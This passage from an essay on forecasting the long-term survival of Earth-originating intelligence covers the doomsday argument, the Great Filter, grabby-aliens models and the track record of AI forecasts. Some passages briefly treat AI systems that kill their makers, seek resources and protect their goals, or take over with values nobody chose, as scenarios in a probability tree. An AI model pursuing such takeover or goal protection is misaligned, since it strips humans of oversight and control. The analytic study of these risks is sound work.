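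*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) describes one way intelligence from Earth could end early. Falling birth rates end humanity, and the machines it leaves behind stop working because they were only tools. Dougan argues that if machines could become conscious, we would see alien ones colonising the galaxy. But a machine may not need consciousness to mine ore or build spare parts. Depopulation would also be slow. If the population halved every 50 years, it would take about 1,600 years to fall from 8 billion to one, and groups that had more children would meanwhile become a larger share of it.

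The danger of a complete end is probably greatest before machines can maintain themselves and before any minds have left the solar system. Machines that maintain themselves could keep running even if a plague killed every human, and a war on Earth can't easily destroy settlements around a thousand other stars.

### Whether intelligence could evolve again

If humans died out and left no machines, Earth would still have crows, rats and octopuses. Any intelligent species descended from them would also count as intelligence from Earth, so human extinction might be only a long interruption.

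We can't judge how likely intelligence is to evolve from the fact that it evolved once alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains why in its account of a 2012 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Whether intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 Earth-like planets or 1 in 10^1,000, all observers will find that it evolved on theirs. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only observe situations that contain observers.

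Octopuses, crows and elephants are better evidence. Humans would be here to study them whether or not they were clever, so the bias doesn't explain why these distant relatives of ours developed considerable intelligence. But none of them has a language like ours. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language as a bottleneck comparable to the genetic code. If that is right, it would still be very difficult for the crows' descendants to evolve symbolic language.

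Surviving animals such as crows would have plenty of time to evolve intelligence, since complex life on Earth probably has about a billion years left. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2020) reports a study in which the astronomer David Kipping puts the odds that intelligence rarely emerges at only 3 to 2, which is close to even. His estimate is for a planet that starts with no life, so the chance of intelligence should be better on a planet that already has such animals.

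Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, built a model in which intelligent life can fall back to "primitive life" and rise again. In their main example, a planet spends an average of 4 billion years in the primitive stage, and then has a 90% chance of moving on to intelligence and a 10% chance of losing all life. With these settings, the chance that intelligence returns within a billion years is

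0.9 × (1 − e^(−1/4)),

or about 20%. This may be too low, because Spahn and Teufl count rats and bacteria alike as primitive. It may also be too high, because the 4 billion years comes from the Earth's own history, which the selection effect could make look unusually fast. Ann's 40% is hard to rule out, and so is 5%.

### The doomsday argument

Some people think we can estimate how long humanity will last without knowing anything about wars or diseases. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that assumes only that we aren't living at a special time. If we divide the whole lifetime of our species into 40 equal parts, there is a 95% chance that we are in neither the first part nor the last. The future will be 39 times as long as the past if we are at the end of the first part, and 1/39 as long if we are at the start of the last. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old,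 so the 95% range for its remaining lifetime is about 5,100 years to 7.8 million years.

Gott had thought of the rule when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. The wall was eight years old, and the rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2.7 to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. One success at 50% confidence proves little, and the rule works badly when we have other information. For example, it would give a healthy one-year-old a 50% chance of dying within a year, which is far too high.

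The answer also depends on whether we count years or people. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) puts the number of humans born so far at about 50 billion. If we are equally likely to be anywhere in the list of all human births, the 95% range is 1.3 billion to about 2 trillion more births. At today's rate of roughly 130 million a year, those births would take between 10 and 15,000 years. The upper limit is about 500 times lower than when we count years, because so many of the people who have ever lived were born recently.

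The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a version that compares particular hypotheses. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that we initially give the smaller total a probability of 1%. If a person is equally likely to have any place in the order of births, the chance of being the 50-billionth is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. Learning that we have that place therefore multiplies the odds of the smaller total by 1,000, from 1:99 to 1,000:99, which raises its probability from 1% to 91%. If the smaller total is right, 150 billion births remain, which would take about 1,150 years at the present rate.

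Someone who started with a one-in-a-million probability of an early end would end up at only about 0.1%, so good evidence for a long future can outweigh the argument. The argument will also always mislead some people. An essay on Edge that defends this kind of reasoning acknowledges that it would have led our ancestors ten thousand years ago to wrongly expect humanity to end soon. The essay argues that if everyone who ever lives bets that they aren't among the first 0.1% of humans, 99.9% of them will win.

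Even if we accept the update, it limits the number of births, not the number of years. If people stop ageing and have few children, the next 150 billion births could be spread over millions of years. People could also build AI systems that outlive them.

### Which minds count

The argument treats each of us as a random member of a group, called the reference class, and its result depends heavily on whether that group includes AI minds. Consider two possible futures in which 200 billion humans live. In the first, all intelligence then ends, and in the second, 10¹⁸ machine minds follow. If the reference class includes only humans, our place among human births is equally likely in both futures, so the argument gives no reason to think either more likely. If it also includes machines, the argument favours the first future by about 5 million to 1.

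The Edge essay concludes that a much larger or longer-lived civilisation of thinking machines is extremely unlikely to replace us, because we would then be among the very first intelligent observers on Earth. This would be a strong argument for the early end of all intelligence. It would also count against most of the futures in the other views, since they contain enormous numbers of minds.

*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) argues that if civilisations commonly build machine minds that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer might well be artificial. Since we are not artificial, we must either conclude that such machines are rare or stop treating ourselves as a random choice from a group that includes them. It is also unclear how to count that group, because a million copies of one program could be a million observers or one.

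Brewer and colleagues think the problem of reference classes is only apparent. Their method requires a group at least as large as the question covers. To find what share of British people are Welsh, we can't consider only Welsh people, but we can safely widen the group from Britain to the world. They also show that one person can make separate doomsday estimates for *Homo sapiens* and for the wider genus *Homo*. More members of the wider group have already been born, so its estimate allows for more future births. By this standard, we can't use a count of humans alone to answer a question about all future minds, and have to include machines. But a critic can still deny that anyone should reason as if they might have been a machine, which the method assumes without proof.

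Haussler (2018), in *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future*, objects that the argument assumes "only the dead lack curiosity". The relevant group is people who wonder about humanity's fate as we do. There may be few of them in the future because everyone died, or because later people already know the answer. Haussler suspects that advanced civilisations will contact young ones before they have time to wonder whether they are alone. He calculates that the fact that we live so early in the period when life is possible favours this theory by a factor of about 100. But he admits that the same evidence can't show whether early civilisations like ours usually survive or destroy themselves.

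### Whether our own existence is evidence

The best-known way to cancel the update is the self-indication assumption. It holds that I should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, because they give me more chances to exist. This multiplies the odds of 200 trillion people, relative to the smaller total, by 1,000 before I consider my place in the order of births. Learning my place divides those odds by 1,000, so the probability of the smaller total returns to 1%.

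However, the assumption supports large populations everywhere, including on other planets. Bostrom illustrates the problem with a "presumptuous philosopher", who hears of two theories of the universe and announces that the one with a trillion times more observers is almost certainly true, before physicists have run the experiment that would decide between them. Brewer and colleagues find a similar problem in a related method proposed by the statistician Radford Neal. In their example, a woman who has spent her whole life in a jail cell concludes from her existence alone, with 99.9% confidence, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

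Brewer and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the probability that a particular person exists by the probability of being that person rather than some other observer. The woman in the cell then learns only that observers can't be so rare that there would probably be none. This method keeps the doomsday update, which they regard as correct but modest, since other evidence can easily outweigh it. Neal's method removes the update but makes the prisoner overconfident. Nobody has found a rule that most people accept in both cases, so it seems unwise to use the doomsday argument to move far from a forecast based on actual dangers.

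### The Great Filter

Astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation. Bostrom (2008) argues in *Where Are They?* that this may be evidence about our own future. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and many planets are billions of years older than ours. A civilisation could spread by sending out spacecraft that mine materials and build copies of themselves. At a tenth of the speed of light, the copies could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. At 1% of the speed of light, they would need only about 20 million years.

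Something must therefore stop nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly. Robin Hanson named this barrier the Great Filter. It consists of one or more very improbable steps between lifeless matter and visible expansion. We have already been lucky if those steps are behind us, but if they are ahead, almost every civilisation at our stage fails, and we have no reason to expect to do better.

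Bostrom looks for candidates for the filter among past steps that happened only once and took a long time. This excludes flight and sight, because they evolved several times. The origin of life is a good candidate, and so is the change from simple cells to cells with a nucleus, which took about 1.8 billion years. He hopes that probes will find Mars sterile. If life had started independently on two planets around one star, its origin could hardly be the improbable step, and more of the filter would probably lie ahead. A fossil fish would be worse news than a fossil microbe, because it would rule out more past steps.

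A future filter would have to stop virtually every civilisation, and asteroids would miss some of them. A collapse that lasted a thousand years would hardly matter, because older planets have had hundreds of millions of years to recover. If an intelligent species died out and another evolved later, the extinction would hardly matter either. Bostrom thinks the most plausible candidate is a technology that almost every civilisation discovers and that almost always destroys its discoverers.

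AI that kills its makers is a poor explanation for why we see no sign of intelligence elsewhere, because the AI would also have to fail to spread. If such AI usually spread, the lack of any sign of it would be evidence that few civilisations had reached the stage of building it, but not that ours is safe from AI.

The filter also doesn't have to kill anyone. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that civilisations may be unable to keep growing exponentially, so those that last may be small and hard to see. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), the difficult step may be moving from industry on a single planet to AI-run industry that extends itself through space. The paper also allows for machines that expand without much visible effect. Bostrom replies to such suggestions that one civilisation that chose to expand could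 fill the galaxy, so every civilisation would have to hold back. This is a good reply to the idea that aliens all prefer to stay at home, but not to the idea that expansion is hard to see.

### How much the silence can show

Suppose M other civilisations in our galaxy have reached our stage, and each had a chance p of expanding visibly. The chance of a silent sky is then (1 − p)^M. If M is 1,000, the chance of silence is 50% when p is about 0.07%, which would be discouraging if it applied to us too. But if M is zero, the sky would be silent whatever p was. How much we can infer about our own future from a silent sky therefore depends on how likely it is that anyone else has ever reached our stage.

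Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that people have overestimated the likelihood of other civilisations by multiplying single best guesses. In their example, nine factors must all go right for a star to have intelligent life, and each has a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average, 0.1, for all nine, one star in a billion has intelligent life. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we repeatedly pick the nine values at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because a few combinations of high values produce very large numbers.

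Sandberg and colleagues applied the same method to published estimates of the real factors and found a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Given those chances, the silence is not very surprising, and they call pessimism about human survival based on that silence unfounded.

That seems a little too strong if the chance that we are alone is 30%. For example, one theory might be that every civilisation at our stage fails to expand, and another that 1% succeed. If there have been 1,000 others whenever we aren't alone, silence is certain on the first theory and has a probability of about 30% on the second, nearly all from the cases where we are alone. If we thought the theories equally likely before observing the silence, we should now give the pessimistic one about 77%. In general, if the chance of being alone is q, silence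 can multiply the odds of pessimism by at most 1/q, which is about 3.3 if q is 30% and 1.1 if q is 90%. Sandberg and colleagues think our uncertainty about how life begins is greater than published estimates suggest, which would make q larger and their conclusion stronger.

The self-indication assumption, which some people use to escape the doomsday argument, raises a similar worry about the filter. Suppose one civilisation in a region of space reaches our stage if the filter is early, and a thousand do if it is late. We see no sign of other civilisations in either case. The assumption then favours a late filter by 1,000 to 1, because a late filter gives us a thousand times as many chances to exist.

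Radio silence is much weaker evidence than the absence of settlers. Spahn and Teufl estimate the chance that we would have received a signal in the roughly 65 years we have been able to. They assume nobody can detect a civilisation from more than 500 light-years away. In their main example, where civilisations send signals for an average of 1,000 years, the chance is 23%. When they draw their settings at random from wide ranges, the median chance is below 42% even when habitable planets are common, and below 6% when life typically takes as long as it did on Earth.

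These figures show that we shouldn't infer much from the lack of radio signals, but they don't show that civilisations survive. Spahn and Teufl assume that the signalling stage lasts between 10 and 10,000 years on average and that nobody settles another star, so a forecaster can't use their model to find out whether minds like ours last a million years.

### Expanding civilisations

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early. It uses Carter's 1983 model, in which a planet has to pass several "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than the planet stays habitable. If there are n steps, the chance of passing them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance.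 Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most intelligent life should appear around them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues find that, on most settings of the model, over 99% of it should appear after today.

Their explanation is that civilisations like ours must arise before a deadline. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand quickly, change how their territory looks and prevent new civilisations from arising in it. Once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, nobody can evolve in an empty region as we did. Our date is then fairly typical of civilisations that arise before the deadline.

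The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the timing of events in Earth's history. They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by treating our own date as typical of when such civilisations start, whether or not our descendants become one. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. If these civilisations expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after the light that would reveal them, so they already occupy most places from which anyone could see them, which is another observation selection effect.

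The results imply that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They also imply that our descendants, if they expand too, will meet another such civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. According to *Grabby Aliens*, the project's website, these civilisations start about once per million galaxies and travel at more than half the speed of light.

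None of this shows how likely our descendants are to survive. But Hanson and colleagues calculate that if even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, the chance of a quiet civilisation becoming grabby is probably below about 1 in 10,000. Finding the ruins of one nearby would therefore be evidence that we won't spread, as fossils on Mars would be in Bostrom's argument. It would be weaker evidence that we will die out, because a civilisation can survive for a very long time while staying quiet.

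The estimates assume that we are typical of civilisations that arise in empty space. If we instead compare ourselves with all intelligent observers, the same kind of reasoning counts against the model. In a universe full of grabby civilisations, nearly every observer would belong to one and live much later than we do, so it would be very surprising to find ourselves on a single planet before any had arrived.

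## The view that the long run cannot be forecast

Sceptics think nobody today can attach useful probabilities to outcomes such as the survival or extinction of intelligence from Earth, so they don't predict either one. They can question the forecasts behind all the other views. For example, the estimate of when our descendants will meet another civilisation depends on guesses about how life evolves, how aliens behave and which observers we should compare ourselves with.

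### Why the distant future might be unknowable

People learn to forecast by finding out when they were wrong. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain knows the next day whether it rained, but someone who makes a forecast for the year 12,000 will never see the result. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) cites research that experts tend to do well on repetitive problems about things, where feedback is quick, and badly on unique problems about behaviour, where it isn't. Forecasting what minds will do in ten thousand years is a problem of the second kind.

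Long-range forecasts also tend to need long chains of assumptions. If a forecast relies on ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chain has only a 35% chance of holding (0.9¹⁰). Small errors in the estimate for each step change this result a lot, to 11% if the true chance is 80% and to 60% if it is 95%. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, a forum post about a forecasting tournament, argues that a longer horizon adds so many steps that the forecasts "read more like opinion polls".

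This is a good reason to distrust any particular story about the future. But the same arithmetic gives a 65% chance that at least one step in the story will fail, which is itself a forecast. It also doesn't show that the story's ending is unlikely, because other routes may lead to the same ending. If three independent chains of ten such steps each led to human extinction, the chance that at least one chain would hold is about 72%.

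Unknown technologies are harder to allow for. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and anyone who could state a future discovery now would already have made it. Kruus (2025) uses this argument in *Axiological Cluelessness* to support the sceptical view.

Popper is right that we can't describe future discoveries in advance, but we can sometimes predict their effects. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep growing exponentially. It did for decades, although he couldn't have described most of the inventions behind this growth. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish progress that comes from "grind", where enough work reliably gets results, from progress that needs a new insight. Chips improved mostly through grind. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis,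 a nineteenth-century conjecture in mathematics, probably needs an insight, so nobody can say when it will come.

Future minds may also be far more intelligent than we are. *Finale*, the closing chapter of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, reports that some readers of his drafts accepted that we can often foresee social changes in worlds like ours, but thought we could not do so for worlds of creatures much smarter than us. A forecaster would have to be about as clever as such a creature to work out everything it would do.

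### Forecasts about AI since 1950

Most of the other views depend partly on AI, which has a long record of forecasts. Researchers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues found them "little better than random guesses". Excluding predicted dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Predictions that differ by decades can't mostly be right, even though nobody could yet score the dates that were still to come.

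Good credentials were not much help either. In 1955 four distinguished researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where they thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Their plan was careful, but the problems took decades. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no special expertise in AI, correctly predicted that optimism about the field would fade and that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of human language. He also suggested, wrongly, that digital computers might be close to their limits. Armstrong and colleagues say that a reasonable person at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus.

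Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, did better. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge whether each had come true by 2011. The volunteers called 42% of the statements they assessed true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues consider this impressive, since many of the predictions were quite specific. But Kurzweil doesn't seem to learn much from his mistakes, since assessments he commissioned himself counted 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147 predictions as correct.

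They conclude that Kurzweil's model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserves more trust than his judgement. More generally, they find that models predicted better than expert intuition alone. Five famous cases are weak evidence for this, because nobody compared a model and an expert on the same question. But the finding fits earlier research they cite, in which experts often got better results by designing a simple model and using its predictions instead of their own.

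Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have worked. Moore's law passes this test fairly well, because it is hard to think of a modern technological civilisation in which computers didn't improve exponentially. Hanson once proposed a model in which growth in brain size, hunting, farming and industry form a series that predicts the date of the next revolution. Hanson's model does worse, because a different climate or less coal in Europe could have changed the dates of the earlier revolutions.

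Experts still seem to misjudge the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) describes a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of difficult programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was only 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved 3 between them, though no single model had solved more than 1. Overall progress was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, but the forecast for 2030 was still about five years too late.

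Forecasters in the Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk made the same kind of error. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares experts with "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate forecasting. On 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress. They disagreed much more about the distant future. In Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. Since neither group was clearly better on the near-term questions, we can't use those results to decide which to believe about the long run.

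### Forecasts over 25 and 100 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people for forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully score until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In both years, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success.

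Each forecast received a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
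| Experts' average score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in score for each extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Experts made better forecasts about nuclear weapons than non-experts did. Over 10 and 25 years, they also easily beat both a rule that predicted no change and a rule that used the actual frequency of change as the probability for every case, though nobody could have known that frequency beforehand. Experts had no significant advantage over non-experts in forecasting changes to borders, where errors grew 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

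If we extend the trends in a straight line, non-experts' forecasts about borders are no better than a constant guess of 50% once they look about 45 years ahead. For nuclear weapons, the same happens at about 110 years. We shouldn't take these dates seriously, but they illustrate how much the useful range of a forecast may depend on its subject.

Only 13 people took part in the study in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered quickly. The scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so they had to round many small risks down to zero. Only three countries changed their nuclear status: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Luck also affected the result. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The results are decent evidence against the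 claim that all forecasting fails after a few years, but they cover only 25 years, which is very short compared with a million.

Hanson's older example of successful forecasting is a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Scott Alexander, reviewing *The Age of Em* on his blog Slate Star Codex, judged only 8 of the article's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw telephone calls to anywhere in the world and cameras that could send pictures across it. He also expected strawberries as large as apples, the disappearance of all animals and insects, and an alphabet without C, X or Q.

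Alexander notes that Watkins's correct predictions were mostly of technologies slightly beyond what already existed. Hanson's other examples, such as a 1967 book that was 80% correct about computers and communications, forecast only 10 to 30 years ahead, and most predict simple quantities. One person's scoring of one article doesn't show how well people forecast a century ahead. But Hanson chose this article as an example of success, so the typical forecast from 1900 was probably worse.

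### Cluelessness and realistic possibilities

Kruus uses this kind of evidence to support much deeper doubt. He cites Popper's argument, and also points out that the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* covers only the next two years and that some demographers advise against forecasting population more than about 30 years ahead. Climate and population projections stop after 80 to 130 years. Yet some philosophers who estimate the value of the future assume that people's lives will be good, on average, for between 100 million and 10 billion years.

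Kruus calls our ignorance about the future's value "axiological cluelessness". The strong form is that we know nothing about how good or bad things will be thousands of years or more from now, so we should consider a good future exactly as likely as a bad one. The weak form is that we are ignorant enough that we should take our ignorance into account when making decisions. He regards the strong form as plausible and the weak form as probable.

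His conclusion is about value, but it depends on the claim that we can't predict what will happen. The economic evidence doesn't show that we are completely ignorant of what will happen. Predictability depends on what we are forecasting as well as how far ahead it is. Astronomers can predict that the Sun will be brighter in a billion years, even though economists can't reliably predict a recession five years ahead. Values are probably more like the economy than the Sun, so the weak form is convincing for values, but it doesn't follow that we know nothing about energy, distance or survival.

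Kruus defends the even split by saying that every possible utopia has an equally plausible dystopian counterpart. This argument doesn't work for most descriptive forecasts. For example, "No mind from Earth exists in a million years" has no natural counterpart. Giving it 50% merely because it is either true or false would be arbitrary, for the same reason that we can't get probabilities by listing possible minds.

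Hopster offers a more modest response, a test for which changes in values are realistic. It excludes Danaher's example of a world that recognises only one good, the pleasure people get from scratching their knees. Nothing we know strictly rules this world out, but we know of no precedent for it and no mechanism that would produce it.

A possibility can pass this test and still be very unlikely. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered it highly unlikely that the Atlantic gulf stream would be overturned this century, but Hopster thinks it should probably count as realistic. The test can also exclude things that later happen. Hopster notes that people clearly articulated sustainability as a value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Someone in 1700 would have struggled to find a mechanism or a precedent for it, and we may have the same trouble with the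 values of the year 3000.

Hopster suspects that predicting which changes in values are likely may be futile. But anyone who rules out the knee-scratching world has already made a rough judgement of likelihood. If we can confidently give that world less than one chance in a million, we aren't completely clueless, though this doesn't help us choose among the many possibilities that remain.

### Hanson's defence of forecasting

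Hanson rejects the claim that we can't foresee how smarter minds will behave. If it were true, he argues, social scientists should find it harder to predict people smarter than themselves. We can extend his point with chess. An average player can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can be almost certain that the grandmaster will beat a beginner.

We can make that prediction because we know the rules and know that the grandmaster wants to win. But people disagree about what AI successors will want. Hanson's subject is easier because ems keep human personalities, so he can apply ordinary social science to them. He told Fitch that he expects practices to continue even when we don't understand them. For example, he predicts that ems will swear because people swear today. This inference is reasonable for copies of people, but much weaker for minds designed by other machines.

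He also describes only the equilibrium, the state in which an em society would settle, not the transition to it. The equilibrium should be easier to predict because many different transitions could lead to it.

Hanson puts the odds that his analysis is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. He still expects it to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10% without assuming that they do. These claims are compatible. If a book makes 100 independent predictions, each with a 93% chance of being right, then on average 93 will be right, but the chance that all of them are right is only about 1 in 1,400.

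However, the details in Hanson's book are not independent, so their number gives readers little protection against a mistake in a basic assumption. In another Econlib (2016) post, Caplan argues that everything depends on which people get copied. He thinks employers would copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, in which case at least 90% of Hanson's details are wrong. Caplan may be mistaken about who would get copied, but he is right that a single false assumption could make hundreds of predictions wrong at once.

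### Forecasts that don't depend on the route

Testing a model by imagining a slightly different history also helps to show which long-run forecasts can survive the sceptic's criticism. Forecasts based on physical limits pass this test easily. Because energy is conserved, every perpetual-motion machine will fail, however clever its builder. The speed of light likewise limits communication across a galaxy.

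Limits often rule out less than they seem to, though. Armstrong and colleagues discuss a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. The proof doesn't rule out a machine that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

We can still predict an equilibrium if we know that some pressure will last and is strong enough to matter. Watkins expected English to lose the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient, but the pressure to remove them was far too weak. Alexander sees the same risk in Hanson's assumption that competition will push future people towards the best institutions. The conditions also have to last, and Hanson says the age of em may be over in a year or two. Some of his readers doubted that understanding it would help with the eras that follow.

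Omohundro's prediction that advanced AI systems will seek resources and protect their goals has a similar weakness. Armstrong and colleagues accept that such drives could emerge in an AI of almost any design, but say that we need further assumptions to show that they very probably would. Many humans turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational, and an AI might be like them. The prediction is more reliable where competitors will exploit any AI that lacks these drives.

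States that are easy to enter and very hard to leave are the best candidates for very long-range forecasts. Suppose that in each century intelligence from Earth has a 1% chance of dying out for good and a 2% chance of forming an order that never ends. After 10,000 years there is only about a 5% chance that neither has happened. If one has, the permanent order is twice as likely as extinction. We can say this without knowing when it happened, who founded the order or what technology they used.

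If both chances are halved, change takes longer, but the order is still twice as likely as extinction. If only the chance of an order is lowered, to 0.5%, extinction becomes twice as likely as the order. A forecaster therefore needs to know the ratio of the two chances and be confident that the order would be permanent. Nobody has measured either chance, but arguments about surveillance, self-maintaining machines or defence in space can give some reason to raise or lower the estimates.

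The criticism is right about detailed histories, which need correct dates, inventions and choices in the right order. Hanson expected brain emulation to arrive before human-level AI. That order looks less likely than it did in 2016, because AI has since improved faster than most experts predicted and nobody has emulated a human brain. If AI does come first, Hanson's two pages on how emulations will swear would probably be useless, but competition among minds that owners can copy cheaply could still push the price of their work down towards the cost of running them.

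## Which disagreements decide the forecast

A forecaster who gives up on detailed histories can still ask a few broad questions and combine the answers. Assadi does this for the view that competition will shape future minds. If competition will decide the outcome unless a world government, strong coordination between independent powers or a strong defensive advantage stops it, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

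Assadi gives no numbers of his own. Suppose Ann gives each of the three factors a probability of 0.6. Their product is 0.216, so she should think an evolutionary future is at least 21.6% likely. This is a minimum because a world government might exist and still do nothing to stop competition.

The formula also assumes that nothing else happens first. If Ann thinks there is a 30% chance that humans will die out or lose control to AI systems before competition has had its effect, she should multiply her result by 0.7, which gives about 15%. Halving any of the three factors would halve this figure. Lowering the chance of extinction or takeover from 30% to 10% would raise it only to 19%.

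### A tree that includes AI successors

Ann's 15% leaves out competition among AI systems that have displaced humans. A forecast about all Earth-originating intelligence has to include it, and the same three questions apply to those systems. Suppose her 30% consists of a 5% chance that all intelligence from Earth ends for good and a 25% chance that AI systems with values nobody chose take over. If she uses 0.6 for every factor in both cases, her forecast looks like this:

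| Outcome | Humans or successors they chose | AI successors nobody chose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government | 28.0% | 10.0% | 38.0% |
| No world government, but strong coordination | 16.8% | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| Neither, but a strong defensive advantage | 10.1% | 3.6% | 13.7% |
| None of the three, so competition decides | 15.1% | 5.4% | 20.5% |
| All intelligence ends | | | 5.0% |

The second column is a simplification, since a single AI that overpowered everyone would be a world government from the start. The last row also has to mean a permanent end. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that if humans died out and most other mammals didn't, another species would build a civilisation. The same questions would then apply to that species.

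Convergence of values has no row because it could happen in any of the first four. It would mainly make coordination easier. Assadi points out that people who share a goal have no collective action problem in the strict sense, though they may still struggle to share information. Someone who expects convergence should therefore lower the second factor.

The table also has no row for the sceptical view. A sceptic would ask why Ann chose 0.6 rather than 0.3. Using 0.3 throughout lowers the chance that competition decides from 20.5% to under 3%.

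### How confident a dismissal has to be

Assadi concludes that people need a specific set of highly confident beliefs to dismiss an evolutionary future. Suppose Ben wants to bring the bound below 1%. Three factors of 0.215 are enough, because 0.215³ is about 0.0099. Ben therefore has to be about 79% confident that each condition will hold if the ones before it have failed. Assadi is right that Ben must be 99% confident that at least one will hold, but Ben can reach that confidence by combining three fairly ordinary opinions.

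He could easily go wrong by estimating the three chances separately and multiplying them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that powerful agents will find it easy to check one another's promises. If they do, world government and coordination each have a 10% chance of failing. If they don't, each has a 67.5% chance. Overall, each still has a 21.5% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is

0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.675²,

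or about 10%, instead of the 4.6% we get by multiplying 0.215 by itself. Ben's bound is then about 2%, twice what he thought.

Defence may have the opposite effect. Conquest is harder where defence is strong, so if no world government ever forms, that is some evidence that defenders have the advantage. If this evidence lowered Ben's last factor from 0.215 to 0.1, his bound would return to about 1%.

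### Whether competition must decide otherwise

The bound also depends on the premise that competition will decide the outcome if all three conditions are absent. Assadi finds it hard to see how anything else could happen, but doesn't prove the premise.

Shulman and Christiano's patient agents are not a counterexample, because their plan works only if the competition ends. Mutual fear is a better candidate. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that any interstellar attack is dangerous for the attacker, because the victim may retaliate. Two powers could then leave each other alone even though neither could stop an attack. They would have to keep the weapons that deter their rival, but might otherwise live as they liked. The paper leaves open how likely retaliation must be to deter an attacker. If Ann thinks there is a 75% chance that competition decides the outcome when all three conditions are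 absent, competition's share of her tree falls from 20.5% to about 15%.

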